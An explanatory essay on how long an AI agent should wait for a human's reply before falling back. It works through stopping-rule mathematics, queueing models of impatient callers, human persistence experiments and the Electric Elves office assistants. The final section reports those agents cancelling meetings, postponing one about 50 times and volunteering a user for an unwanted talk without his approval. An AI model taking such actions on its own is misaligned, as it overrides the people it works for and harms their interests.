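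Conversely, they conclude that if replies are memoryless and the loss from waiting does not accelerate, an agent that was right to hand over the decision should leave it with the user indefinitely. With a mean reply time of ten hours and a loss of 4 per hour of delay, the expected loss from the remaining wait is 40, whether the agent has just asked or asked two days ago. The gain from an answer is still 76. The total loss may turn out to be large, but the agent never expects the rest of the wait to lose more than the answer would add.

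Their simulations are consistent with this. They generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers, with memoryless reply times and a penalty for waiting that grew exponentially, and computed the best plan for each group. When the penalty grew very slowly, most of these plans gave control to the best decision-maker and left it there. When it grew fast, most gave that decision-maker a short time to answer before the agent took control back.

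When the cost of delay accelerates, waiting indefinitely can be far worse than deciding at once, even if the user normally replies quickly. In the model of Scerri and colleagues, for a small meeting with the user in her office and a mean reply time of five minutes, an immediate decision by the agent is worth 14.8, asking first and then deciding is worth 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely is worth −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, waiting indefinitely is worth −2 × 10¹⁷. That figure is an artefact of the exponential cost function, since no late meeting does that much harm. Waiting can stop being worthwhile at much lower delay costs. In the database example with a mean reply time of ten hours, the expected gain is 7.6 per hour, so holding is no longer worthwhile if the delay cost rises permanently above that.

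### Other reasons to wait indefinitely

Waiting indefinitely can still be optimal when the reply rate falls, as long as the rate never drops below the cut-off. Sherzer and Kerner make a similar distinction for customers whose expected remaining wait gets longer as they wait. If it grows without bound, as with the Pareto distribution, they will eventually leave. If it has an upper bound, a large enough reward can keep them waiting forever. For the user who may be at a workstation or carrying a handheld device, the reply rate falls from 6.5 per hour towards 1 per hour as the silence continues, but the expected remaining wait never exceeds an hour. With an answer gain of 76 and a delay cost of 4 per hour, the agent should keep waiting.

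If holding causes no further loss, the cut-off is zero and any chance of a reply makes waiting worthwhile. This can happen once a delay has done all its damage, and Scerri and colleagues assume that every decision eventually reaches that point. Even then, the agent should set a very long limit rather than wait forever. If 20% of questions never get a reply, an agent that waits forever gets 0.8 × 96, or about 77, on average. One that waits for a very long time and then falls back gets almost 81, because it also gets the 20 from falling back when no reply comes.

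The alternatives to waiting may also be unacceptable. If the agent may not deliver a partial result without the engineer's approval, its only alternative to waiting is the deletion at −55. This raises the answer gain from 76 to 151 and the longest acceptable mean wait from 19 to nearly 38 hours. An engineer who takes 30 hours on average is now worth waiting for, since waiting yields −24 and the deletion −55. If a rule also forbids the deletion without permission, the agent has to wait at any reply rate. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) presents software for scientific agents with such a rule, under which no level of autonomy allows the automatic approval of a permission request or a high-risk confirmation.

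### Other reasons to fall back at once

The agent should fall back at once whenever the reply rate stays below the cut-off for the whole wait, even if the rate rises and falls. Waiting until any deadline is then worth less than falling back now.

A risk of harm can also make an otherwise worthwhile wait not worth it. With a mean reply time of ten hours, holding gains 7.6 per hour and loses 4 to delay, a net gain of 3.6 per hour before counting the risk. If the old server's failure would leave the agent with −100, a 3% chance of failure per hour cancels this gain. If it would leave the agent with −3000, a 0.12% chance per hour does so. As long as the risk is constant, the agent should either fall back at once or wait indefinitely, because the net gain from holding has the same sign at every moment.

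The agent may also need to fall back at once because the fallback is about to disappear. In the earlier example, the engineer has a two-hour meeting and then an hour at her desk before her holiday. If the chance of a reply in that hour is 25% instead of 50%, and the fallback remains available, holding for the three hours is worth 0.25 × 96 + 0.75 × 20 − 12 = 27, so the agent should hold. But if the client will accept a partial result only during the first hour, the agent gets nothing if she doesn't reply. A refusal would also be worth zero, which reduces the value of her answer to 95. Holding is now worth 0.25 × 95 − 12, or about 12, so the agent should take the 20 at once.

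A disappearing fallback matters much less if the agent would have waited indefinitely anyway. With memoryless reply times averaging ten hours, losing the fallback reduces the value of an indefinite wait only from 56 to 55, because the agent needs it only if the engineer says no.

### When nobody will ever reply

Electric Elves, the office assistant that Scerri and colleagues built, originally waited indefinitely whenever it had learned to leave a decision to its user. Sometimes the user did not respond, and the user's coworkers were left waiting in a meeting room.

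Waiting indefinitely is ruinous if there is any chance that no answer will ever come and the losses from delay keep growing without limit. Suppose the engineer never sees 1% of the agent's questions and answers the rest after ten hours on average. An agent that waits indefinitely then has a 1% chance of an infinite loss, so its expected value is minus infinity. A time limit prevents this, but a very long one can still be worse than falling back at once.

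| Chance that no reply ever comes | Waiting is worse than falling back at once if the limit exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 891 hours |
| 10% | 81 hours |
| 20% | 35 hours |

This is consistent with the all-or-nothing result, because a constant or rising reply rate implies that a reply will come eventually, while a chance of permanent silence makes the rate fall. In the 1% case, the rate starts at almost 0.1 per hour. After two days without a reply, the chance that the engineer will never reply is about 55%, and the reply rate has fallen to 0.045 per hour, below the cut-off of 0.053.

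*Walk versus Wait* ends with an example of the same problem. Chen and colleagues' traveller concludes that the laziest strategy is the best and sits down to wait for the bus, until a friend tells him that it is a holiday and no buses are running. Mandelbaum and Shimkin quote an early study of telephone exchanges in the Stockholm area, where callers who had misdialled often heard no ringing tone and could have waited forever. Mandelbaum and Shimkin added a fault state to their model for such cases, in which a caller waits without knowing that no operator will ever answer.

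Electric Elves at first used a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided for itself. This ended the indefinite waits, but once, when the time ran out, the agent wrongly cancelled the research group's weekly meeting. A time limit helps only if the agent has an acceptable action to take when the limit expires.

If the agent has no acceptable alternative to holding, its designers can reduce the cost of holding. *Research-Native by Construction* describes a system in which the software can check whether anyone is attending to a paused question. If nobody is, the worker can stop spending "instead of waiting forever", and the permission request still isn't approved automatically.

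## When is a finite deadline right, and how long should it be?

If the reply rate starts above the cut-off c/Δ and later falls below it for good, the agent should wait until the rate falls to the cut-off and then stop waiting.

An agent with a log of past questions can find that moment by counting. In the database example, the cut-off is 4/76, or about one reply an hour for every 19 open questions. In the company's log, 4 of the 28 questions still open after three hours got a reply in the fourth hour, so the agent should hold through it. If only one of the remaining 24 got a reply in the fifth hour, and the rate kept falling after that, the agent should stop waiting after four hours.

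### Silence as evidence

Suppose the engineer sees the agent's question with probability π and then answers at a constant rate μ. Otherwise the message was lost or she is on leave, and she never answers. Each hour of silence makes it more likely that she never saw the question, so the expected reply rate falls.

Let π be 0.8 and μ be 0.2 per hour. The odds that she has seen the question then start at 4 to 1, and if she has seen it, she takes five hours on average to reply. An hour of silence is certain if she hasn't seen it and has an 82% chance if she has, so each silent hour multiplies the odds by 0.82. The expected reply rate is μ times the chance that she has seen the question.

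| Hours of silence | Chance that she has seen it | Reply rate per hour | Value of a plan to give up at this hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.160 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 77% | 0.153 | 27.3 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.128 | 41.5 |
| 8 | 45% | 0.089 | 49.4 |
| 12.1 | 26% | 0.053 | 51.1 |
| 24 | 3% | 0.006 | 45.2 |
| 48 | under 0.1% | under 0.001 | 26.4 |

The best deadline is 12.1 hours. To derive it, start with the chance that the question is still open after t hours, which is πe^(−μt) + 1 − π. Replies arrive at that moment with density πμe^(−μt), and dividing the density by the chance gives the reply rate:

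h(t) = πμe^(−μt) / (πe^(−μt) + 1 − π).

Setting this equal to c/Δ and multiplying out gives πe^(−μt)(μΔ − c) = (1 − π)c, and solving for t gives

t* = (1/μ) ln[ π(μΔ − c) / ((1 − π)c) ].

In the example, μΔ is 15.2, so the expression in square brackets is 0.8 × 11.2 / (0.2 × 4) = 11.2. Its logarithm is 2.42, and dividing by 0.2 gives 12.1 hours. If the expression is less than 1, the logarithm is negative and the agent should fall back at once. It should also fall back at once if μΔ is no larger than c, because then waiting wouldn't be worthwhile even if an engineer had certainly seen the question.

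The agent can also apply the rule without a clock, by stopping when the chance that she has seen the question falls to c/(μΔ), which is 26% here. If it kept waiting, it would still have about one chance in four of eventually getting an answer, but it should stop because the wait would bring nothing in the other three cases.

The last column of the table comes from

V(t) = M + π(Δ − c/μ)(1 − e^(−μt)) − (1 − π)ct.

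The middle term is the gain when she has seen the question, and the last term is the time wasted when she hasn't. Stopping much too early is the worse mistake. The first hour of waiting adds more than 7 to the plan's value, whereas adding an hour to an already very long limit removes only (1 − π)c, or 0.8. A 24-hour limit loses about 6 compared with the best one, and a one-hour limit loses about 24. Only a limit of more than 56 hours is worse than falling back at once.

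Errors in π have modest effects for the same reason. An agent that believed she sees 95% of its questions would wait almost 20 hours and lose about 3 in value. One that believed she sees half of them would stop waiting after five hours and lose about 6.

The deadline depends on how quickly she answers when she is there, but a slower engineer doesn't always call for a longer wait.

| Mean reply time if she has seen it | π = 0.5 | π = 0.8 | π = 0.95 |
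|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.9 hours | 4.3 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 2 hours | 4.3 hours | 7.1 hours | 10.2 hours |
| 5 hours | 5.1 hours | 12.1 hours | 19.9 hours |
| 10 hours | Fall back at once | 12.8 hours | 28.4 hours |

When someone who normally answers within an hour is silent, the silence soon becomes strong evidence that she is away. The agent has to wait longer to learn the same thing about a slow replier, because her silence is weaker evidence. But waiting for a slow replier is also less worthwhile, and in the first column this second effect outweighs the first when her mean reply time reaches ten hours.

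### Callers who will never be served

The fault state that Mandelbaum and Shimkin added to their model of telephone callers has the same structure. Each caller joins the real queue with probability q, and with probability 1 − q she goes to a position where nobody will ever serve her. If F is the distribution of waits in the real queue and F′ its density, her hazard rate is

H(t) = qF′(t) / (1 − qF(t)).

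As t grows, the density in the numerator shrinks towards zero while the denominator approaches 1 − q, so the hazard rate must eventually fall, however small the chance of a fault. Mandelbaum and Shimkin also consider a fault in the whole system, which may be down for a fraction 1 − q of the time. A single caller can't tell a lost call from a general breakdown, and her calculation is the same either way. Likewise, an agent with one open question doesn't need to know whether its message was lost or the engineer is on holiday.

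Parts (ii) and (iii) of their Proposition 2 cover cases where the hazard rate falls. In part (ii), the rate only falls. If it crosses the caller's cost–benefit ratio, she should hang up at the crossing; otherwise one of the two extremes is best, as before. In part (iii), the rate first rises and then falls, which they regard as the simplest pattern that allows for both a typical waiting time and an eventual loss of hope. The rate may now cross the ratio twice. The crossing on the way up is a minimum, as with uniform replies, so the caller has to compare hanging up at the second crossing with hanging up immediately.

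A two-hour meeting gives the engineer a reply rate of this kind if she can't see messages during it and the earlier numbers apply afterwards. The agent should then give up 12.1 hours after the meeting ends, or 14.1 hours after asking. Delay during the meeting takes 8 off the value of this plan, leaving 43.1, well above 20. If the delay cost were 7 per hour instead of 4, the best limit would be 9.7 hours. At a delay cost of about 7.15, the best limit drops from more than nine hours to zero, because the gain after the meeting no longer makes up for the delay during it. Mandelbaum and Shimkin prove that a caller's best waiting time changes continuously with her cost–benefit ratio except for one possible jump of this kind. A small error in the estimated delay cost can therefore switch the decision between waiting more than nine hours and not waiting, though near the jump the two choices are worth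 almost the same.

When the model includes the fault state, callers give up after different finite times, as real callers do. Mandelbaum and Shimkin show that the system again has exactly one equilibrium, and that callers with lower cost–benefit ratios wait at least as long as those with higher ones. The equilibrium takes one of two forms. In the first, some callers leave very soon after joining and others leave throughout the wait. In the second, callers who don't hang up immediately all stay until at least a certain time, after which they begin to leave.

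### Replies with a long tail

A reply can be certain to come and still not be worth waiting for. Suppose the reply rate after t hours is α/(s + t), where α and s are positive constants. The chance that the question is still unanswered is then (s/(s + t))^α. This falls as a power of the waiting time, much more slowly than the exponential curve for memoryless replies, so very long delays are more common. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

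McGuire and Kable (2011), in *Time-interval statistics adaptively modulate decision makers' willingness to wait for delayed outcomes*, say that such distributions tend to arise where fast and slow processes mix, as in email, where most replies come quickly and a few take very long. They add that uncertainty about a constant rate has the same effect, since it amounts to a mixture of fast and slow repliers. The formula α/(s + t) is exactly the rate an agent should expect if the engineer's replies are memoryless and the agent's uncertainty about her rate follows a gamma distribution, a standard distribution for positive quantities, with shape α and mean α/s.

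The rate only falls, so Proposition 2(ii) applies. Setting α/(s + t) equal to c/Δ gives

t* = αΔ/c − s.

With α = 0.8 and s = 2 hours, the reply rate starts at 0.4 per hour and the deadline is 0.8 × 19 − 2 = 13.2 hours. The mean reply time is infinite, as it is whenever α is 1 or less. An agent that compared this mean with the longest mean wait worth accepting, 19 hours, would fall back at once and get 20, whereas waiting up to 13.2 hours before falling back is worth 61.

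The mean reply time is infinite because of rare, extremely long waits, but it determines the value of waiting only for an agent that will never give up. An agent with a deadline waits until the reply arrives or the deadline passes, whichever comes first. Its average wait here is five hours. It has an 80% chance of getting an answer by the deadline, so its expected gain is 0.80 × 76 = 61 and its expected loss from the delay is 20.

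| Give up after | Chance of a reply | Expected hours of waiting | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 28% | 0.8 | 37.7 |
| 4 hours | 58% | 2.5 | 54.6 |
| 13.2 hours | 80% | 5.0 | 61.0 |
| 24 hours | 87% | 6.7 | 59.4 |
| One week | 97% | 14.3 | 36.6 |
| 30 days | 99% | 22.5 | 5.4 |

The longer a request goes unanswered, the longer the agent must wait from that point for an even chance of a reply. This wait is 2.8 hours at the start and 21 hours after 13.2 hours of silence.

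The two formulas give similar deadlines in these examples, but the deadlines differ widely when an answer is worth more. If the answer gain were ten times as large, at 760, the deadline under a chance of permanent absence would rise only from 12.1 to 25 hours, because the gain appears inside a logarithm. Under the power law it would rise from 13.2 to 150 hours, because the deadline is almost proportional to the gain. After a day of silence, an agent facing possible permanent absence is almost sure that nobody is there, while an agent facing the power law expects a late reply and has reason to wait for it. An agent with a valuable question therefore needs to know the distribution of late replies as well as typical ones, which is hard to learn from few cases.

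### Nights and weekends

Mandelbaum and Shimkin doubted that callers would imagine anything more complicated than a hazard rate that rises once and falls once. An agent that sends questions to an office needs a more complicated model, because people's reply rates fall every evening and rise every morning.

Suppose the engineer works from 9:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, doesn't read messages outside those hours, and replies at a rate of 1 per hour when she is at work. The agent asks its question at 18:00, just after she has left. The reply rate is now zero, which is below the cut-off. But on a Tuesday she will be back in 15 hours and will take about another hour to reply. The expected 16-hour wait loses 64 to the delay, so waiting for her reply is worth 96 − 64 = 32 and the agent should hold. On a Friday she won't be back for 63 hours. The expected wait is then 64 hours, so waiting is worth 96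 − 256 = −160 and the agent should fall back at once.

(These figures leave out the chance that she is at work for a whole day without answering, which is about 1 in 8,000.)

The longest mean wait the agent can accept is 19 hours, and the reply itself takes one of those hours, so the longest absence worth waiting through is 18 hours. On a weekend, the remaining absence falls to 18 hours at 15:00 on Sunday, and a question that arises after then is worth holding until Monday.

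If the agent holds overnight, its deadline must not expire before morning. A five-hour deadline on the Tuesday question would expire at 23:00, after a loss of 20 with no chance of a reply. This is worse than either falling back at once or waiting for the engineer.

Now suppose the agent asks at 16:00 instead. On any weekday it should hold until 18:00, and the chance of a reply by then is 86%. If none has come, the reply rate falls below the cut-off at 18:00, and the plan's value reaches a local maximum, meaning that stopping then is better than stopping slightly earlier or later. On Friday, this is the best time to stop. On Tuesday, continuing until morning is worth 32, against 20 for stopping. The plan's value has another local maximum at 18:00 on every later working day, and the agent has to compare all of these with one another and with falling back immediately.

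Shimkin and Mandelbaum also discuss a "myopic" caller, who doesn't make this comparison and hangs up at the first local maximum, as soon as waiting a little longer stops being worthwhile. They consider this behaviour plausible because people may decide from moment to moment whether to keep waiting, and because a caller who usually leaves early has little experience of long waits and may assume that things will only get worse. An agent built this way would give up every evening at 18:00, which would be right on Fridays but wrong on the other four weekdays, even if it had years of logs in which replies resumed each morning.

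The conclusion about Tuesday depends on how likely the engineer is to come in. If there is a 20% chance that she has started a holiday, the best plan in the morning is to wait 4.3 more hours, which is worth 73.4 at 9:00. The overnight delay reduces this to 13.4 at the time of asking, so the agent should fall back at once. Holding overnight is worthwhile only if the agent is at least about 87% sure that she will be at work the next day.

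The Friday result depends on a different assumption, that an hour's delay on Saturday night does as much harm as one on Monday morning. This may be true if the company pays for the old server by the hour. If the only harm is that colleagues can't use the new database, and they don't work at weekends either, the delay does no harm until Monday at 9:00. The expected loss is then 4 for the single working hour, and holding over the weekend is worth 92.

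### Delay costs that accelerate

A finite deadline can also be right because the delay cost rises over time. With memoryless replies at 0.1 per hour, holding brings an expected gain of 7.6 per hour, so an agent with a constant delay cost of 4 per hour would wait indefinitely. But suppose the delay cost starts at zero and rises by 0.4 per hour each hour, as it might when more and more people find that they can't work without the database. After t hours the delay cost is 0.4t per hour, which reaches 7.6 at t = 19, so the agent should stop waiting then.

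| Give up after | Constant cost of 4 per hour | Cost rising by 0.4 each hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 43 | 57 |
| 19 hours | 51 | 62 |
| No limit | 56 | 56 |

An unlimited wait has the same value in both columns because the expected total loss is 40 in each. When the rate of loss rises over time, a 19-hour limit raises the plan's value by 6, because much of the expected loss comes from the few very long waits that the limit cuts off.

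In *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues*, Shimkin and Mandelbaum show that waiting costs of this kind are enough to make callers hang up after a finite time, even without a fault state. If C′(t) is the marginal cost of waiting at time t and R(t) is the value of being served then, a caller's utility can peak only where the hazard rate crosses the ratio C′(t)/R(t) from above to below. The hazard rate doesn't have to fall for this to happen, because the ratio can rise past it. In their model, the hazard rate rises throughout the wait but can't exceed the rate at which the operators together finish calls. They assume that every caller's ratio eventually rises above that limit, so everyone who isn't served eventually leaves.

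The ratio can also rise because R(t) falls. Suppose the delay cost is constant at 4 and replies are memoryless, with a rate of 0.1 per hour. The answer gain starts at 76 but shrinks by 2 each hour, because the engineer's permission becomes less useful as the migration window closes. Holding is worthwhile only while the answer gain is above 40, so the deadline is 18 hours.

Discounting alone produces no deadline if replies are memoryless. *Strategic Customer Behavior in an M/M/1 Feedback Queue with General Payoffs* (Taylor and Wang, 2025) models customers who lose nothing directly by waiting, but whose reward shrinks by a constant percentage per unit of time. Taylor and Wang think a linear cost suits short waits, such as for a haircut, and discounting suits long ones, such as for a kidney transplant. If the agent's payoffs are all discounted at a rate r and it has no other cost, it should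 hold only when hΔ > rM. With memoryless replies, neither side of this inequality changes during the wait, so discounting only sets the reply rate below which the agent should fall back at once. Taylor and Wang also point out that discounting at a constant rate is mathematically the same as a constant chance that the whole process ends without a reward, which is the agent's risk of harm with D set to zero.

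### How long people wait

Callers' behaviour suggests that people learn how long to wait from how long answers usually take. Zohar, Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2002), in *Adaptive Behavior of Impatient Customers in Tele-Queues*, analysed calls to a bank's telephone centre during 1999. For each quarter-hour of the working day, they compared the average wait over the year with the share of waiting callers who hung up. For callers seeking technical help with the bank's internet service, whom they treat as experienced, the average wait was about 100 seconds at 8:30, 140 at 17:45, 180 at 18:30 and 240 at 23:30. In all four periods, about 38% of those who had to wait hung up.

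These callers did not give up more often when the wait was longer, which suggests that they did not have a fixed amount of patience. New callers, such as people asking about an advertised offer, did give up more often. When their average wait rose from 80 to 120 seconds, the share who hung up rose by about 12.5 percentage points, and it rose by the same amount again between 120 and 160 seconds.

Zohar and colleagues also estimated how long the experienced callers were willing to wait. When a caller was answered after a minute, the records didn't show how much longer she would have waited. Similarly, when a caller hung up after a minute, they didn't show how much longer the answer would have taken. The researchers corrected for both gaps with the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Estimated patience rose by slightly more than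 one second for each extra second of expected wait. They had too little usable data to make the same estimate for new callers.

Experience may not explain the whole contrast, because the two groups were calling about different things and people who ring a bank at 23:30 may differ from those who ring at 8:30. The result also seems to conflict with the idea that callers weigh the benefits of waiting against the drawbacks, since a longer expected wait makes each minute on the line less productive. Zohar and colleagues note that such reasoning can explain callers who become less patient when service gets worse, whereas these callers became more patient.

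The chance that no reply will ever come removes some of the conflict. In the agent's problem with π = 0.8, the best deadline grows from 4.3 to 12.1 hours as the mean reply time grows from one hour to five, while the share of questions on which the agent gives up rises only from 21% to 27%. A caller who suspects her call may have been lost has the same reason to allow more time when the lines are busy. The bank's records don't show whether its callers reasoned this way or got used to waiting.

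Experiments can test this more directly, because the experimenter chooses the delays. McGuire and Kable recruited 40 people in a New Jersey shopping mall and gave each ten minutes at a laptop. When a light came on, a participant could either wait for it to go out and earn 15 cents, or take 1 cent at any moment and start again after two seconds. For half the participants, the delay was equally likely to be anything up to 12 seconds. For the others, it came from a heavy-tailed distribution in which half the delays were under 3.6 seconds and a quarter were between 15.9 and 90 seconds. McGuire and Kable didn't tell the participants which delays to expect.

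The best policy was always to wait in the first group and to give up after about two seconds in the second. Someone following the best policy for their group would earn about $11.25 in ten minutes.

| | Uniform delays | Heavy-tailed delays |
|---|---|---|
| Best time to give up | Never | About 2 seconds |
| Median willingness to wait, out of 11 seconds | 9.7 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Median earnings | $10.69 | $7.29 |

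The groups began to differ within about the first minute. People in the heavy-tailed group often started to wait and then changed their minds, which was the right thing to do even though it looks like a failure of self-control. The same two psychologists, McGuire and Kable (2012), argue in *Decision makers calibrate behavioral persistence on the basis of time-interval experience* that when the length of a delay is uncertain, someone who gives up partway may be acting on what she has learned from waiting.

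Participants with heavy-tailed delays earned only about two-thirds of what they could have, while those with uniform delays came close to the maximum. McGuire and Kable suggest that a finite deadline is harder to learn because people can give up too early or too late. They also suggest that some people were inclined to be patient from the start, since several kept waiting a long time even when giving up sooner would have earned them more.

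Fung, Bode and Murawski (2017), in *High monetary reward rates and caloric rewards decrease temporal persistence*, gave the same kinds of delay to each participant in alternating five-minute blocks, with a different coloured token for each kind. They analysed 48 of their 50 volunteers, excluding two who never quit in some of the blocks. At any moment during a wait, participants were about three times as likely to quit when the delays were heavy-tailed.

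The task also tests the cut-off rule. Waiting for one token uses time that could be spent on the next, so the delay cost is the average earning rate under the best policy. For heavy-tailed delays, Fung and colleagues calculate that the best policy earns $5.70 in five minutes, or 1.9 cents per second. The gain from waiting successfully is 14 cents, so the cut-off is 1.9/14 = 0.136 per second. The hazard rate of their distribution falls to that level after 2.13 seconds, which is the quitting time they found by comparing the earnings of different policies. For uniform delays, the hazard rate starts below the cut-off and rises above it after about four and a half seconds, and the best policy is never to quit.

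Later work has repeated the main result but also found large differences between people. In *The effects of acute stress on the calibration of persistence*, participants who had been through a stressful procedure still waited 6.45 seconds longer on average in the setting that rewarded patience than in the one that didn't. *Test-retest reliability of task-based measures of voluntary persistence* reports that people vary substantially in how long they initially wait and how far they adjust. In a study by Fung and colleagues, participants fasted for four hours, then half were given a sweet drink with calories and the others water. With uniform delays, where quitting was never the better choice, those given the sweet drink were about 26% more likely to quit at any given moment.

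## When should the deadline depend on the situation rather than the clock?

In the last section's problems, the agent could work out its deadline when it sent the question. Each hour of silence made a reply less likely, but the agent knew in advance by how much. It could set a timer for 12.1 hours and check nothing else until the timer rang or the engineer answered.

A fixed timeout is optimal if nothing the agent observes during the wait, apart from the passing of time, bears on the delay cost, the risk of harm, the values of its options or the reply rate. The agent's prospects after five hours, for example, are then the same whatever it has seen, so if holding is better than stopping in one case, it is better in all of them. The agent can therefore work out the right decision for each hour before the wait begins and set the timeout at the first hour when it should stop.

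The agent can set a time limit at the start even if the costs and the reply rate will change, provided they change on a schedule it knows. For example, because of an engineer's working hours, the agent needs different limits on a Tuesday evening and a Friday evening, but it can choose either limit when it starts waiting.

If the condition fails, the agent generally needs a deadline that depends on the state. Backward induction labels every state "hold" or "stop", and the best rule is to hold until the state enters the region labelled "stop". If the state consists only of the hours waited, that region may be everything after the timeout. If the state also includes how busy the server is or where the engineer is, the agent may stop after ten minutes on one occasion and after two days on another.

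### A system that turns busy

Suppose the engineer's replies are memoryless and arrive at a rate of 0.1 per hour, so she takes ten hours on average. The old server is quiet when the agent asks, and holding costs 1 per hour while it stays quiet. Traffic picks up for good at a constant rate of 0.05 per hour, or after 20 hours on average. From then on, holding costs 12 per hour because customers run into the half-finished move. The change in traffic doesn't affect how fast the engineer replies. Her answer is still worth 96 and the fallback 20.

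The chance of a reply brings in 0.1 × 76 = 7.6 per hour whether the server is quiet or busy. While it is quiet, holding therefore has a net gain of 6.6 per hour. Once it is busy, holding has a net loss of 4.4 per hour, and because the server never becomes quiet again, the agent should fall back immediately. The wait ends when the reply comes or when traffic picks up, whichever is first. The two rates add up to 0.15 per hour, so the wait lasts 1/0.15 = 6.67 hours on average, and the plan is worth

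20 + 6.6 × 6.67 = 64.0.

An agent that can't see the traffic has to work with averages. After t hours, the server is still quiet with probability e^(−0.05t), so the expected delay cost is 12 − 11e^(−0.05t) per hour and the net gain rate is

7.6 − 12 + 11e^(−0.05t) = 11e^(−0.05t) − 4.4.

This reaches zero when e^(−0.05t) = 0.4, which gives a timeout of 20 × ln 2.5 = 18.3 hours. To find the value of a timeout u, multiply the net gain rate by e^(−0.1t), the chance that the question is still open, and add it up from 0 to u:

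V(u) = 20 + 73.3 × (1 − e^(−0.15u)) − 44 × (1 − e^(−0.1u)).

At 18.3 hours this comes to 51.7. With no limit, both exponentials vanish and the value is 20 + 73.3 − 44 = 49.3.

| Plan | Chance of an answer | Mean hours held | Expected loss from delay | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall back at once | 0% | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Fixed timeout of 10 hours | 63% | 6.3 | 18.9 | 49.2 |
| Fixed timeout of 18.3 hours | 84% | 8.4 | 32.2 | 51.7 |
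| Wait indefinitely | 100% | 10 | 46.7 | 49.3 |
| Fall back when the server turns busy | 67% | 6.7 | 6.7 | 64.0 |

The ten-hour timeout and the state-dependent deadline hold for about the same time on average and get an answer about as often. But the timeout loses 18.9 to delay and the state-dependent deadline loses only 6.7, because it holds only during hours when delay does little harm.

The best fixed timeout yields 12.3 less per question than the state-dependent deadline. Of this, 9.5 is lost because the agent holds for an average of 2.2 hours after the server has turned busy, at a net loss of 4.4 per hour. The other 2.8 is lost because the agent sometimes gives up too soon. In 6.4% of cases, the question is still open and the server still quiet after 18.3 hours, and the agent then takes 20 when its position is worth 64. A shorter timeout would make the agent give up too soon more often,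 and a longer one would make it hold more often after the server turns busy. The agent can avoid both mistakes by watching the traffic, so a way to do so is worth up to 12.3 per question.

The deadline should depend on an observation only if that observation can change what the agent should do. Suppose the busy server raised the delay cost to only 5 per hour. Holding would still gain 2.6 per hour, so the agent would wait indefinitely whatever the traffic did, and watching the traffic would be worth nothing.

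The rule also depends on the change being permanent. If busy periods end, an agent that holds through one loses 4.4 per hour but may return to the quiet state, where its position is worth 44 more than the fallback. If they end at a rate of r per hour, the chance of returning is worth 44r per hour, which exceeds 4.4 when r is above 0.1. The agent should therefore hold through busy periods that last less than ten hours on average. An agent that looked only one instant ahead would fall back at the start of each one.

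### News about the person

The engineer's own situation can change the deadline as much as the server's can. In the last section's example, there was an 80% chance that she had seen the question, and if she had, she took five hours on average to reply. With a delay cost of 4 per hour, the best deadline was 12.1 hours and the plan was worth 51.1.

Suppose that just after asking, the agent gets proof that she is there and will reply. Her reply rate is then a constant 0.2 per hour, well above the cut-off of 0.053, so the agent should wait for the answer with no deadline. Waiting is worth 96 − 20 = 76, where the 20 is the expected loss from delay. If the agent instead gets proof that she will never reply, for example because the message went to the address of someone who has left the company, the deadline becomes zero and the agent takes its fallback, which is also worth 20. An agent that always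 got one of these signals at the start would average 0.8 × 76 + 0.2 × 20 = 64.8. That is 13.7 more than it would average without them, and more than it loses in three hours of delay.

Most signals are weaker than proof. The formula for the deadline can be written with the odds that she has seen the question, which start at 4 to 1:

t* = (1/μ) × ln[ odds × (μΔ − c)/c ].

A signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio L, which is the signal's probability if she has seen the question divided by its probability if she hasn't. This moves the deadline by (ln L)/μ, or 5 × ln L hours in the example. Suppose a single look at the company's chat program shows her as online 60% of the time if she has seen the question and 20% of the time if she hasn't. Then "online" has a likelihood ratio of 60/20, or 3, and "offline" has a likelihood ratio of 40/80, or 0.5.

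| What the agent learns | Likelihood ratio | Deadline, counted from when it asked |
|---|---|---|
| She is there and will reply | Infinite | None |
| The chat program shows her online | 3 | 17.6 hours |
| Nothing | 1 | 12.1 hours |
| The chat program shows her offline | 0.5 | 8.6 hours |
| She will never reply | 0 | Fall back at once |

The deadline shifts by the same amount whether the agent checks after one hour or nine. After nine hours, though, seeing "offline" ends the wait immediately, because the new deadline of 8.6 hours has already passed. If the agent checks again a minute later and still sees "offline", it has learned almost nothing new, so taking another 3.5 hours off the deadline would wrongly count the same evidence twice.

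A read receipt doesn't prove that she will reply, since people read questions and forget to answer them. If one in ten people who open a question never answer it, a receipt that arrives straight after the question leaves the odds of a reply at 9 to 1. The deadline then moves from 12.1 to 16.1 hours.

A signal can also affect the deadline before it arrives. When the agent reaches its 12.1-hour deadline, there is still a 26% chance that the engineer has seen the question. The agent may know that a shared calendar will soon show whether she has. If she has, waiting for her answer is worth 56 more than falling back. If she hasn't, the agent loses 4 per hour until the calendar shows this. Weighted by probability, the gain is 14.7 and the loss is 2.9 per hour, so the agent should wait past its deadline if the signal is due within five hours. The exact limit is 1/μ, the engineer's average reply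 time.

### The office assistants at USC

Electric Elves, the office assistant discussed in earlier sections for its indefinite waits and mistaken cancellation, began with fixed rules about waiting and later moved to rules that depended on the situation. It ran from June to December 2000 at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where about ten people in a research group each had an agent called Friday. Friday rescheduled meetings when its user was late, put its user forward to give talks, ordered lunch and posted its user's location on a web page. It reached people through a box on their computer screen, a handheld device or a mobile phone. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) recall in *Electric Elves* that the project set out to study how software agents coordinate with one another, and that the question of how much agents should decide for themselves was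 one of several that came up unexpectedly.

The hardest and most frequent decision was whether to tell the other people at a meeting that the user would be on time. The user normally knew, but Friday could only estimate this, partly from a GPS device.

In the first version, Friday learned two decision trees from its user's past answers. One tree predicted what the user would want, and the other whether the user would want to be asked. When the second tree told Friday to ask, Friday waited without limit, until the researchers added the five-minute timeout. Scerri and colleagues list four failures that followed once the system was running day and night. One was the cancellation of the weekly research meeting when the time ran out. The other three were as follows:

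- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another put off a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- A third volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give, after another timeout.

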